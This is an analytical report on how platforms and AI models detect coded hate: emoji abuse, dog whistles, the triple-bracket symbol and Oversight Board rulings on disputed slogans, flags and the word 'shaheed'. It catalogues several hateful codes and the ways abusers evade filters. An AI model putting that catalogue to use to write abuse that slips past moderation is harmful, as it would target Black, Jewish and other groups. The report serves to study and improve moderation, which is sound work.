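Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), a page the company updated on April 10, 2026, suggests that the design may be changing. Meta's newer AI systems will work alongside the classifiers and human reviewers, and the classifiers' training data will include samples of content that the new systems have acted on. The effect on missed abuse depends largely on whether the new systems also examine posts that the classifiers would leave up, which Meta does not specify.

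### HatemojiCheck and newer tests

Even if the two posts had reached a language model, it might have misread them. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HatemojiCheck, the first systematic test of emoji-based hate, before chatbots were common. The test has 3,930 short English cases that cover seven ways of using emojis in hateful sentences, together with harmless variations and versions without emojis. The paper cites the racist emojis that followed England's defeat in the Euro 2020 final as an example of the problem.

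Perspective API correctly classified 98% of sentences like "I hate [group]" when the group was named in words, but only 14% when an emoji replaced the name. When emojis replaced both the group and either the threat or the insult, it got none right. It also wrongly flagged 80% of sentences that named the group in words but used a friendly emoji in place of the threatening verb. Apparently it relied heavily on the group's name and gave little weight to the emoji.

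Kirk and colleagues then asked trained annotators to write sentences with emojis that a different classifier would get wrong, and retrained it on the results. Training on about 2,000 examples from the first round raised the classifier's F1 score on such sentences from 0.49 to 0.77. Its score on text without emojis hardly changed. Two more rounds brought almost no further improvement. Much of the original weakness therefore came from a lack of examples, which a company can fix cheaply. But the HatemojiCheck sentences are deliberately simple and unambiguous, and a model could classify all of them correctly and still get the Brazilian video wrong.

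*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025), a more recent test, focuses on ambiguity. It contains 1,000 sentences with an emoji, each paired with two alternative contexts. In one example, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement, and the context is either surprising news or a discussion of military action. The model has to explain the emoji correctly in both contexts.

| | Both meanings right | Both right when the meaning depends on social intent |
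|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 48.0% | 28.5% |

The models often defaulted to an emoji's most common figurative meaning, whatever the context. One figure supporting this looks wrong. The study reports that GPT-4 gave different answers in the two contexts only 41% of the time, but it must have done so at least 58.8% of the time to get as many pairs right as it did. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, and the test covers meaning in general, not hate.

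The newest evidence comes from *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, November 2026), which begins with TikTok images that mock Black people as monkeys and gorillas. One had 3.9 million views before its removal. The team then used image generators to recreate racist scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu toys in place of people. Human annotators confirmed that the 4,370 resulting images were still hateful. GPT-5.5 detected 73.9% of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 42.5%.

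Chu and colleagues improved detection by adding a step that converted the characters back into people before classifying the scene. Their method had an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set that also included harmless images, compared with 0.86 for the best existing detector. A moderation model could treat the Brazilian post similarly by first identifying whom the monkey represents. Chu and colleagues did not test their method on pictures of monkeys, which may be easier to classify because the racist comparison is so well known, or harder because so many of them are innocent.

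Giving a model the surrounding post can worsen its performance. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested nine models on memes with and without the accompanying post. Adding the post lowered macro F1 for six of them, including GPT-4o. A platform therefore needs to check that its model uses context well before relying on that context.

These studies do not show how well the best current models interpret the monkey emoji itself. A direct test would place the same emoji-only comment under a zoo video, a Black footballer's photo and a friend's joke, and measure wrong removals and missed abuse.

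### Auditing the training data

The Board recommended that Meta audit the data it uses to train its hateful conduct classifiers, and periodically update that data with examples of emojis in all languages and new hateful uses. The Board will consider the recommendation implemented once Meta shares detailed results of the first audit and the improvements it will make.

Meta marked this "Implementing in Full", but did not clearly promise a new audit. It said that the data already includes hateful emojis in many languages, that it generally updates the data daily with content from user reports, and that it monitors the classifiers' precision. It will "consider how to share relevant insights" with the Board in confidence.

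Daily updates also don't guarantee correct labels. Meta trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, and reviewers had judged both of these posts acceptable. If either post entered the training data before July 2025, it would have trained the classifier to treat this use of the emoji as acceptable. Precision can't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't count the abuse that a classifier misses.

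Relabeling random samples of posts, as Meta could do for reclaimed slurs, would also help with the monkey emoji if annotators saw the main post above each comment. Meta could then correct old labels as well as add new examples.

The Board also recommended that Meta better coordinate its measures against hateful campaigns that target people without naming them, which Meta classed as work it already does. The Board's other recommendation was to actively monitor hateful emojis before, during and just after major sporting events such as the World Cup. Meta agreed, and said it has working groups that protect athletes' accounts and can, where necessary, search for hateful comments before anyone reports them.

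### The 2026 World Cup

Racist abuse was a prominent problem at the tournament, held in North America in June and July. The players' union FIFPRO described "a growing pattern of abuse" online and in person, according to Associated Press' *FIFPro union says players at World Cup need more protection* (2026). Jamaica Observer's *Brazil calls on UN and FIFA to combat World Cup racism* (2026) reported that Brazil's top human rights body urged the United Nations and FIFA, football's world governing body, to act, citing slurs against France's Kylian Mbappé and other players.

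The most detailed figures come from FIFA's Social Media Protection Service, which scans posts for abuse of players, coaches and officials. FIFA (2026) reported that the service examined about 6 million posts and comments during the group stage and sent 225,000 to human reviewers, who confirmed 89,000 as abusive. About 60% of the flagged posts were therefore false alarms. This error rate is workable because people check the flags, but a platform that removed posts automatically at the same threshold would delete many acceptable ones.

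In the 2022 group stage, the service found 6,700 abusive posts. The 2026 tournament had 48 teams instead of 32, but the service examined only a third more posts, while the share it identified as abusive rose about tenfold. FIFA acknowledges that better detection contributed to the increase, so the figures don't show that abuse itself grew tenfold.

Over the whole tournament, the service confirmed about 240,000 abusive posts among 17.1 million, according to Ammon News' *More than half of monitored players and officials received abusive messages* (2026). Of the 1,606 people it monitored, 812 received at least one abusive post. Racism accounted for 12% of the abuse, or roughly 29,000 posts. One person received more than 10,000 abusive posts, 40% of them racist.

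These figures are not broken down by emoji or platform, so they can't show whether Meta's monitoring worked. But the service reported the abusive comments to the platforms, according to LAOLA1's *Über die Hälfte der WM-Akteure wurde über Social Media beleidigt* (2026), so Meta could count how many of those on Facebook and Instagram its own systems had already caught. It could publish the result in the World Cup update it has promised the Board.

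## Coded phrases and the triple brackets

A dog whistle, such as "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish", depends on most people missing its coded meaning, whereas most people who see a monkey emoji under a Black footballer's photo understand the insult. Ordinary annotators will usually miss the coded meaning too, so a classifier trained on their labels will mostly learn the harmless reading.

### One phrase, two audiences

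The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready propose that listeners who know a code recognize it partly from the speaker's persona, the kind of person who would phrase things that way. Mendelsohn and colleagues adopt this account.

Some dog whistles convey only the speaker's persona. The phrase "wonder-working power" signals to evangelical Christians that a politician is one of them, without changing the meaning of the rest of the speech. "Cosmopolitan" also changes whom the sentence is about.

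Suppose 2% of the speakers in a debate are antisemites, who attack "cosmopolitans" in 30% of their speeches, while other speakers do so in 2% of theirs. A listener who knows this and hears the phrase in a speech can apply Bayes' rule:

P(antisemite | phrase) = 0.02 × 0.30 / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23.

A listener who doesn't know the code has no reason to revise the 2% estimate. Even a listener who knows it would be wrong about three times in four if they accused everyone who used the phrase, so a speaker who denies the coded meaning is often believable.

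Scholars disagree about whether the speaker must intend the coded meaning. The legal scholar Ian Haney-López treats intent as essential. The philosopher Jennifer Saul accepts that people can use a dog whistle unintentionally, for instance by repeating a phrase without recognizing the code. Lee and Kosse instead place dog whistles on two scales: the size of the in-group and how conventional the coded meaning has become. If they are right, a list that only includes or excludes a phrase loses a lot of information.

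### Why the labels are unreliable

In 2019, Senator Josh Hawley called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". Mendelsohn and colleagues use the speech as an example of a dog whistle. In the passage they quote, Hawley accuses a "cosmopolitan elite" of looking down on attachments to place, nation and religion, but doesn't mention Jews. An annotator can't tell from the passage alone whether he meant them. Labeling it antisemitic would accuse him of something he didn't explicitly say, but labeling it acceptable would miss the coded meaning if there was one.

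A platform can ask members of the targeted group how they understand a post that uses a reclaimed slur. Asking is harder with a dog whistle, because the people who know it best are the ones who use it, and explaining it to outsiders would defeat its purpose. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups whose codes they study. Jewish readers may recognize "cosmopolitan" as a dog whistle from experience, but even they can't be sure what a particular speaker meant.

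The dispute about intent also affects how annotators label posts. If someone shares a conspiracy theory about George Soros without realizing it is antisemitic, an annotator who follows Haney-López would not call it a dog whistle, but one who follows Saul could. Since annotators cannot observe intent, a platform probably has to judge posts by how readers are likely to understand them. This will sometimes be unfair to people who repeat a phrase innocently.

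### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They took them from research, news coverage, blogs and wikis. Each entry gives the coded meaning, the persona, an explanation with its source, and at least one real example. Racist, antisemitic and transphobic phrases are the most common, with over 70 entries each. The glossary also separates formal phrases, which mainstream politicians might use, from informal ones that began online, and sorts them by how they work:

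| What the phrase does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Signals only the speaker's persona | Symbols, names that members use for themselves, references to a shared culture |
| Names a policy, value or other concept | "Law and order", "sex-based rights" |
| Refers to a group through a stereotype | "Cosmopolitan", "inner city" |
| Replaces a group's name with an arbitrary or similar-sounding word | Substitutes for slurs that white supremacists invented on 4chan |
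| Uses a person or institution to stand for a group | George Soros, Willie Horton |

They then tested GPT-3, an early large language model, in two ways. In the first, they gave it each phrase and asked what it meant. When the prompt included a definition of dog whistles and the word "secretly", 54.3% of the answers contained the coded meaning. With neither, only 8.5% did. GPT-3 had evidently learned many of the coded meanings in training, but it seldom gave them without a hint.

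In the second test, GPT-3 had to list dog whistles itself. Across all the prompts, it named 153 of the 340 (45% recall). It named 69.4% of the formal phrases but only 12.9% of the informal ones (about 19 of 147). Recall was lowest for transphobic phrases, possibly because many of them are recent.

Recognizing a coded phrase in a post is a different task from knowing what the phrase means. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested recognition only briefly, with GPT-4, which correctly explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city" in real sentences but made mistakes on three other examples.

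Mendelsohn and colleagues also ran 7,665 hateful sentences through Perspective API, built by filling 237 templates with the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle. On average, sentences with dog whistles scored lowest for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. Those with slurs also scored lower than those with ordinary names such as "Jewish". They suggest that the service may not have recognized some slurs as referring to a group. This fits the results of the emoji tests, in which the service relied heavily on a group's name.

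A lower score can be correct, though, because a sentence that expresses hatred of bankers is usually about bankers. A classifier that scored it like hatred of Jews would be wrong most of the time. The templates show that replacing a name lowers the score, but they don't measure how often the service misses coded abuse in real posts.

### Silent Signals and the search for coded uses

A moderator can't tell from a glossary alone whether "soy" in a post refers to beans or insults a man as effeminate. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used a language model to separate coded uses of such phrases from ordinary ones. They searched the US Congressional Record and 45 controversial Reddit forums for the glossary's phrases and found about 7.1 million passages, then processed a random sample of just over 100,000.

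The Silent Signals dataset has 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles, and about four-fifths of the examples come from Reddit. To build it, researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of dog whistles, the coded meaning of one phrase and a batch of about ten passages, and asked which passages used the phrase in that sense. They repeated this three times for each phrase and kept a passage only if GPT-4 called it coded every time.

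When GPT-4 consistently labeled a passage as coded, it was right about 96% of the time on a small set that the researchers had labeled themselves. When they checked 400 examples from the finished dataset, the figure was 85.3%. At that rate, about 2,400 of the 16,550 examples don't fit the glossary's definition. Asking the same model three times removes random errors but not systematic ones, because the model repeats those in every run.

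Some of the mismatches were still coded uses, but with a different meaning from the one in the glossary. The glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but many Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting these as correct raises precision to 89.4%. The glossary was only about a year old, so either it had missed this sense or usage had already changed.

Most of the remaining errors involved what Kruk and colleagues call referential speech, in which someone discusses a prejudice without sharing it. They cite Representative Cynthia McKinney's 2001 warning that the Muslim world feared a "war against Islam". A system that acted on this label would have penalized a critic of Islamophobia.

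Kruk and colleagues' example of a deliberate dog whistle is also questionable. In 2003, Senator Robert Byrd warned that Americans would face a greater threat from "terrorists lying in wait". The researchers read this as a coded reference to Muslims, but the quoted sentence makes sense as a literal warning about terrorists. If their other labels include similar judgments, even the 85.3% may be too high.

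People without special knowledge do worse. Kruk and colleagues showed 100 sentences, half of them containing a dog whistle, to 62 crowdworkers and four language models. The workers correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 67% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4 without examples. They defined the dog whistle correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the best model, Gemini with examples. A platform that relies on untrained annotators to label coded abuse will therefore train its classifier on many of their mistakes.

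### Finding phrases that no list contains

GPT-4 could separate the senses of "soy" because the prompt told it what the coded sense was. A new dog whistle has no recorded definition to include in the prompt. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, called FETCH!, of whether a system can discover such phrases. The system is given a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that appear in it, and has to find the rest.

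They scored the results with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because every wrong suggestion costs a human reviewer time:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The earlier methods mostly looked for words that appear in similar contexts to known codes. Sasse and colleagues state that all these methods scored below 5%, though their results include one score of 5.9%. Their new system, EarShot, first finds the posts most similar to those containing a known dog whistle. One version then uses a language model to list any dog whistles in these posts. Another filters the posts, for instance with a hate speech classifier, and extracts their most important words.

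| | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | About 16,000, all with a dog whistle | About 300,000 | 7 million |
| Best earlier method, F₀.₅ | 5.9% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Best version of EarShot, F₀.₅ | 23.3% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Precision of that version | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Recall of that version | 56% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The Reddit posts came from Silent Signals, so every post contained a coded phrase. Twitter is the more realistic test, and judging by the percentages, 136 phrases remained to be found there. The best version of EarShot found two. Another version found 82, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in an earlier preprint of the paper that this performance was not good enough for real use.

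The test can be too harsh, because it counts a suggestion as correct only if the glossary lists it, so a system that discovered a new dog whistle would lose points. It can also be too easy, because the phrases it treats as new are old ones that the researchers withheld, and the language models' training data may have included the glossary. EarShot had particular trouble with recent codes, which are the ones a discovery system most needs to find. One example is "jogger", which racists began using for Black people in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery.

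A system that was better at finding hidden meanings could also expose people who use coded language to protect themselves, such as those living under censorship and minorities who fear attack. It wouldn't distinguish neo-Nazis from dissidents. Sasse and colleagues recommend that people review the system's output, but this helps only if dissidents can trust whoever the reviewers work for.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

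The language models in EarShot were small even for their time. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,000 TikTok captions and Bluesky posts from October 2025 to May 2026. Two trained annotators marked any coded expressions and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers then tested three models with two main kinds of prompt, one of which described the ways people encode meanings.

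| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on posts, basic prompt | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Macro F1 on posts, descriptions added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Coded expressions found, basic prompt | 48% | 62% | 53% |
| Coded expressions found, descriptions added | 62% | 66% | 59% |

The models often detected that a post contained coded language but missed at least a third of the individual expressions. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

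They may also overstate how well the same models would detect dog whistles. The posts contain many kinds of coded language, much of it harmless. Some of it is visibly odd, such as altered spellings, whereas "cosmopolitan" looks normal in a political speech. The two annotators agreed closely about which posts were coded (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85), which would be surprising for a collection of deniable political phrases.

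Sometimes the model doesn't know the coded meaning at all. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic language in French, describes a post that compared the cost of something to the cost of "teachers and Swedes". In some French online communities, "Swedes" is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini took the post to be about prices and actual Swedes. The study notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake. Adding more such annotators would only make the wrong label look more certain.

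One remedy is to use annotators who study the group in question. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang (not the similarly titled study of slurs), gave experts a word with examples of its use and asked whether it belonged to a particular group's language. With this method, experts don't have to guess a word's meaning from a single post, but they still have to notice the word first.

### The triple brackets

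The triple brackets went from obscure code to public protest in a few weeks. They began as a sound effect on an antisemitic podcast, *The Daily Shoah*, which played an echo when its hosts spoke Jewish names. WBUR (2016) dates this to 2014. Antisemites then wrote the echo as three pairs of brackets around a name, as in (((Name))). According to the ADL's entry on the symbol, this was fairly uncommon until the spring of 2016, when some antisemites began using it in replies to Jewish journalists.

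A browser extension called Coincidence Detector automated the practice by adding the brackets to names it identified as Jewish on web pages. *Why are there triple brackets around names on social media?* (Speed, 2016) reported that its users then organized attacks on the people it marked. Google removed the extension from its store in early June 2016, and the ADL listed the brackets as a hate symbol about a week later.

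By then Jewish users were putting the brackets around their own names. Jeffrey Goldberg of The Atlantic did so in early June, and CBS News' *Neo-Nazis tag (((Jews))) on Twitter as hate speech, politics collide* (2016) quotes him citing how LGBT activists had reclaimed "queer". The Jewish Chronicle found people doing the same on Facebook. Non-Jewish supporters joined in, and the ADL counts thousands of people who changed their screen names, far more than had used the brackets in attacks.

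One difference from reclaiming a slur was that outsiders could take part. Outsiders who call a gay man "faggot" in solidarity are unlikely to be welcome, but a non-Jewish person could add the brackets to their own name and make it harder for antisemites to single anyone out. Guessing who was Jewish would therefore have been the wrong way for a classifier to identify acceptable uses, and it would also have created a dangerous list.

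Other supporters reversed the brackets, as in )))Name(((. Some antisemites then adopted the reversed form in their screen names to show that they were not Jewish or were hostile to Jews. Both forms soon had a hateful use and a friendly one.

### A detector from May 2016

A detector trained on tweets from before the protest would have learned, correctly, that three pairs of brackets around a person's name usually mean the writer is marking that person as Jewish. Suppose that in mid-June, 500 people a day each tweet someone else's name in brackets once, while another 2,000 people, who have bracketed their own screen names, each tweet five times a day.

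If the detector receives the screen name along with each tweet, it flags 10,500 tweets a day. These include all 500 attacks, but also 10,000 tweets by protesters, whatever their subject. Precision has fallen to about 5%, but recall is still 100%, so a platform that measured only how much abuse it caught would not notice the problem. If each removal also counted as a strike against the account, the platform would soon suspend the targets of the campaign and their supporters, while someone who had attacked a single journalist might get one strike.

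A detector that receives only the tweet's text would avoid most of these errors, but it would still flag Goldberg's explanation of what he was doing and news reports that showed the symbol.

A model retrained on the June tweets might make the opposite mistake and miss the attacks. If 95% of the tweets with bracketed names are harmless, a model that doesn't distinguish screen names from the text of the tweet will learn to ignore the brackets. A better solution is to give the model, as an input, whose name is in the brackets, because people who bracket their own name are usually protesting, unlike most people who bracket someone else's. This doesn't require guessing anyone's religion, but it fails for the reversed brackets, which both sides used on their own names.

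Arviv, Hanouna and Tsur (2021), in *It's a Thin Line Between Love and Hate*, studied tweets containing triple brackets from May and June 2016. They selected about 7,000 English-speaking users who had used the symbol at least three times, and labeled 1,000 of them by hand. Of these, 170 were spreading hate, 55 were discussing the symbol, and 775 used it for something else, such as a virtual hug or a radio broadcast. Even at the height of the antisemitic campaign, a rule against the brackets alone would have been wrong about most of these users.

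They trained a model to find the hateful users. Using only a user's own tweets, it had an F1 score of 0.61 (or 0.65, based on the reported precision and recall). When they added tweets by the people each user often mentioned and information about the user's position in the network, F1 rose to 0.80. At the reported precision and recall, the first model would find about 103 of the 170 hateful users among all 1,000 labeled users and wrongly flag 46 others. The second would find about 120 and wrongly flag 10.

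This is better evidence for using social context than the MultiPRIDE results on author biographies. But Jewish journalists also mention the extremists who harass them, and Arviv and colleagues found that some people discussing the symbol were near the center of the network because hateful users kept replying to them. The study had no separate label for people who bracketed their own names, so we can't tell from its scores whether the model would have classified them correctly.

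### The risks of relying on a glossary

A platform that loaded the glossary into a keyword filter would remove a lot of ordinary speech. The glossary includes "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", and Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the harmless meanings of most terms may be more common than the coded ones. A few entries, such as the Yiddish word "goy", come from the targeted group.

Silent Signals gives a rough idea of how often these phrases carry a coded meaning. GPT-4 classed about one in six of the sampled passages as coded. Even if it missed half of the coded ones, only about 28% of the passages that matched a glossary phrase would be coded. Most of the passages came from forums that the researchers chose for being controversial, so the share on an ordinary platform is probably lower.

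The glossary can also reflect one side of a political argument. It lists "sex-based rights" as a transphobic dog whistle, with an explanation taken from a blog post. Some people use the phrase to disguise hostility to trans people, while others use it to openly state a view about women's legal rights. A classifier that treated the phrase as proof of coded hostility would favor one side of that dispute.

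Nobody should use the glossary as a ban list, and Mendelsohn and colleagues don't recommend doing so. A language model can use a glossary entry as background and judge each post in context, as GPT-4 did for Silent Signals. This is much better than matching keywords, though an entry that calls a phrase transphobic may bias the model toward that reading. To test for this effect, a platform could classify the same posts with and without the entry, then have annotators from both sides of the dispute label the posts whose classification changed.

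A phrase can also stay on a filter's list after it stops working as a code. In 1988, a television advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough. Critics soon denounced it as racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked which members of Congress mentioned Horton, using a score that places members on a scale from liberal to conservative based on their votes. The members who mentioned him in 1988 were very conservative on average, but the average quickly became more liberal, and the name stopped working as a dog whistle. A filter that still treated it as one would mostly catch people criticizing the advertisement.

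Mendelsohn and colleagues call their work a "living glossary" and invite the public to submit new entries and examples. This helps with missing codes, but people who submit a phrase have usually just seen someone abuse it, and few will report that a phrase has become harmless. Someone has to look for those phrases deliberately. The Horton method is one way to find them, since a sudden change in who uses a phrase is a good reason to review it.

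An outdated entry may still do harm when a language model makes the final decision, even if the model has enough context to recognize that a post criticizes the advertisement. In Silent Signals, GPT-4 had the context, but most of its clear mistakes were still about people who discussed a prejudice without endorsing it. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a platform should test it on critics' posts before trusting it.

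Deleting old entries is risky too, because a faded code can return and GPT-3 rarely explained a code without a hint. It would be safer to keep the entry and record who used the phrase in each sense, when and where. The ADL's page on the triple brackets already does much of this, describing the attacks, the protest and the reversed brackets in order. A model given that history could at least consider that a bracketed screen name might belong to a Jewish journalist.

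## A slogan, a flag and an honorific with disputed meanings

Supporters and opponents of the slogan "From the river to the sea" argue openly about its meaning, unlike the users of a dog whistle, and each side can point to people who use the slogan as that side describes. A platform that writes a rule about such a sign has to take a position in a political dispute, and its classifiers then apply that position to every post they score. The Oversight Board has considered three such signs since 2024: the slogan, South Africa's apartheid-era flag and the Arabic word "shaheed".

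### "From the river to the sea"

The slogan "From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, where Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies lie. Palestinian protesters have used the phrase since the late 1940s. Some want equal rights for everyone on that land, some want a single state, and some want an end to the occupation. Hamas adopted the phrase in its 2017 charter, and other people who want to destroy Israel or drive out its Jews use it too. Israel's Likud party used its own version in 1977, promising that between the sea and the Jordan "there will only be Israeli sovereignty".

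The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) concerns three Facebook posts from November 2023, the month after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its war in Gaza. One was a comment with the slogan as a hashtag, next to #DefundIsrael and hearts in the colors of the Palestinian flag. Another was an image of watermelon slices spelling out the slogan. The image had about 8 million views, and 937 people reported it. The third was a Canadian community organization's statement of solidarity with Palestinians of all faiths. Meta left all three up, and the whole Board agreed that they broke no rule.

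The members disagreed about how to treat the slogan in general. The majority held that it has no single meaning, so Meta should remove a post that uses it only for its other content, such as a call for violence or the words "go back to Poland". A minority thought the October 7 attacks had changed what the slogan conveys. They wanted Meta to presume that anyone who uses it is glorifying Hamas, unless the post clearly shows otherwise, as these three posts did.

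The two rules differ mainly on posts that contain the slogan and little else. Suppose 1,000 people post it, and 50 of them mean to endorse Hamas, but only 20 do so openly. Of the other 950, 400 make it clear that they don't endorse Hamas. The majority's rule removes 20 posts and misses 30 endorsements. The minority's rule catches all 50 but also removes 550 posts by people who don't support Hamas. If 500 of the 1,000 meant to endorse Hamas, the minority's rule would look much better. Nobody has published the real share, and Meta told the Board that it had done little research on how people use the phrase.

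Researchers working for the Board counted public Facebook posts with the slogan. The number in English rose from about 1,400 in the six months before the attacks to 82,082 in the six months after, while the number in Arabic rose only from 1,600 to 2,880. They found no posts that explicitly supported the attacks or called for the death of Jews, but they could see only what was still online, and Meta had probably removed the worst posts.

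The majority also opposed using the slogan "as a signal to trigger enforcement or review". Such use is hard to rule out with a trained classifier, which uses any phrase that helps it predict the labels. If the slogan was more common in posts that reviewers removed than in those they left up, the classifier may give higher scores to posts that contain it, even though no one intended this. Meta could check by replacing the slogan with "free Palestine" in a set of posts and seeing whether the scores fall.

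The majority may go too far on human review, since a reviewer can read the whole post and leave it up. Their concern about automated enforcement is more convincing because Meta had temporarily lowered the scores at which its systems removed certain content during the war. Even a small increase in a post's score could therefore have led to its removal.

### How Germany and other countries have read the slogan

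After the October 2023 attacks, Germany's Interior Ministry designated the phrase a slogan associated with Hamas. An administrative court in Münster held that the phrase alone could not count as incitement because it has several meanings. In a preliminary ruling, the higher administrative court of another German state agreed that it could have several meanings, but declined to lift a ban on its use at a demonstration because of the ministry's order.

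By mid-2024, the ministry had changed the slogan's legal status, but neither court had treated the link to Hamas as its only meaning. The courts also addressed different questions, one about incitement and the other about whether a ban could stay in place for the time being. A dataset that recorded only "allowed" or "banned" would make the rulings look more contradictory than they were.

Authorities in other countries also disagreed about the slogan. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn it as "an antisemitic call to arms". In Britain, a home secretary encouraged police to treat the slogan as a breach of the law, but London's Metropolitan Police declined to adopt a blanket ban. A court in Prague allowed a demonstration that the city had tried to prohibit because of the slogan.

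When German government bodies asked Meta, under local law, to restrict posts containing the phrase, Meta blocked the posts only in Germany. This way, one country's interpretation doesn't limit what people elsewhere can see, but Meta also has to avoid labeling the blocked posts as violations of its worldwide rules in its classifiers' training data.

### South Africa's old flag

The orange, white and blue flag was South Africa's national flag from 1928 to 1994, a period that includes all of apartheid, the system of racial segregation introduced in 1948. After people displayed it at protests in 2017, the Nelson Mandela Foundation went to court. In 2019 the Equality Court ruled that "gratuitous display" of the flag is hate speech and racial discrimination, with exceptions for art, scholarship, journalism and other uses in the public interest. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in April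 2023.

White nationalists abroad have adopted the flag too. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in the United States in 2015, wore it as a patch on his jacket. But some South Africans associate it with their own lives. One commenter on the Oversight Board's *Posts Displaying South Africa’s Apartheid-Era Flag* (2024) wrote that many people had grown up under it and that nobody could change the country's history.

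The Oversight Board's decision *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025) concerns two Facebook posts from the run-up to the May 2024 election. One shows a white soldier holding the flag, with a caption asking people to share the picture if they "served under this flag". The other combines the flag with apartheid-era pictures, including one of a whites-only beach. The caption calls this time the "good old days" and tells readers to "read between the lines", followed by a winking face and an "OK" hand, which white supremacists use as a sign for "white power". Meta left both posts up.

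The Board unanimously found that both posts broke Meta's rule on dangerous organizations and individuals, which also covers hateful ideologies. The majority considered them prohibited "unclear references" to white separatism, and a minority considered them glorification. The majority still voted to leave the posts up, because it thought they were unlikely to lead to imminent violence or discrimination and that removal would therefore be disproportionate. Experts had told the Board that white supremacist rhetoric was not a major issue in the election.

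The minority wanted both posts removed to protect the equality of non-white South Africans. They argued that no one can display the flag innocently unless they condemn what it stood for, and that comments under the posts showed readers had understood the message. This argument is more convincing for the second post. The veteran in the first may simply be remembering his service, but the wink and "read between the lines" in the second make an innocent reading hard to believe.

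The soldier post violates the written rule, but the Board's final decision left it up. If one team labeling training data followed the rule and another followed the decision, their classifiers would learn opposite labels for the same picture.

### "Shaheed"

The usual English translation of "shaheed" is "martyr", but the Arabic word has a wider range of uses. People apply it to soldiers, to those who die in accidents or disasters, and to victims of terrorism. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosque shootings. "Shaheed" is also a first name and a surname. Extremists use the word to honor people who died carrying out attacks.

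Until 2024, Meta treated "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. It removed posts that used the word this way and gave the users severe strikes, even for news reports. The Oversight Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as “Shaheed”* reports Meta's estimate that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The rule covered a resident's complaint about the state of a road named after a listed person, if the road's name included the honorific. It also covered a human rights defender's report, using the word, that a government had executed a listed person without trial.

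Meta began reconsidering the rule in 2020, could not reach an internal consensus, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023. In March 2024 the Board called Meta's approach "overbroad". It recommended that Meta remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one or advocacy of doing so, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. News reports, neutral discussion and condemnation would be exempt even then. Meta had suggested six signals, including any military language.

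The Board had delayed its opinion after the October 2023 attacks to find out whether the war had changed how people used the word. Of more than 12,000 public posts that its researchers reviewed, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or organization. They are therefore weak evidence about the old rule, which applied only to listed people, and Meta had already removed many of the posts most relevant to it. But Meta also told the Board that it had seen no change in how people used or understood the word, so the war apparently had not changed its meaning, even though the minority thought it had changed the slogan's.

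Meta tested the three signals on posts from its most affected markets and agreed to adopt them in July 2024, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024). Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team afterwards found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. News events may explain part of the increase, and the figure doesn't show how many of the added posts honored terrorists. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) had warned that the looser rule could promote such content, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules.

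### Rules, experts and dates

A written rule can bring a political reading into a classifier. Meta's list of dangerous organizations and individuals is at least as extensive as the US government lists it draws on, and Meta won't consider removing an entry that is still on one of those lists. Meta names Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism as hateful ideologies. It told the Board that white separatism includes apartheid, but its examples for reviewers, such as "yes, I am a white nationalist", did not mention apartheid. A reviewer who knew little about South Africa could easily have missed the connection. The Board asked Meta to list apartheid separately.

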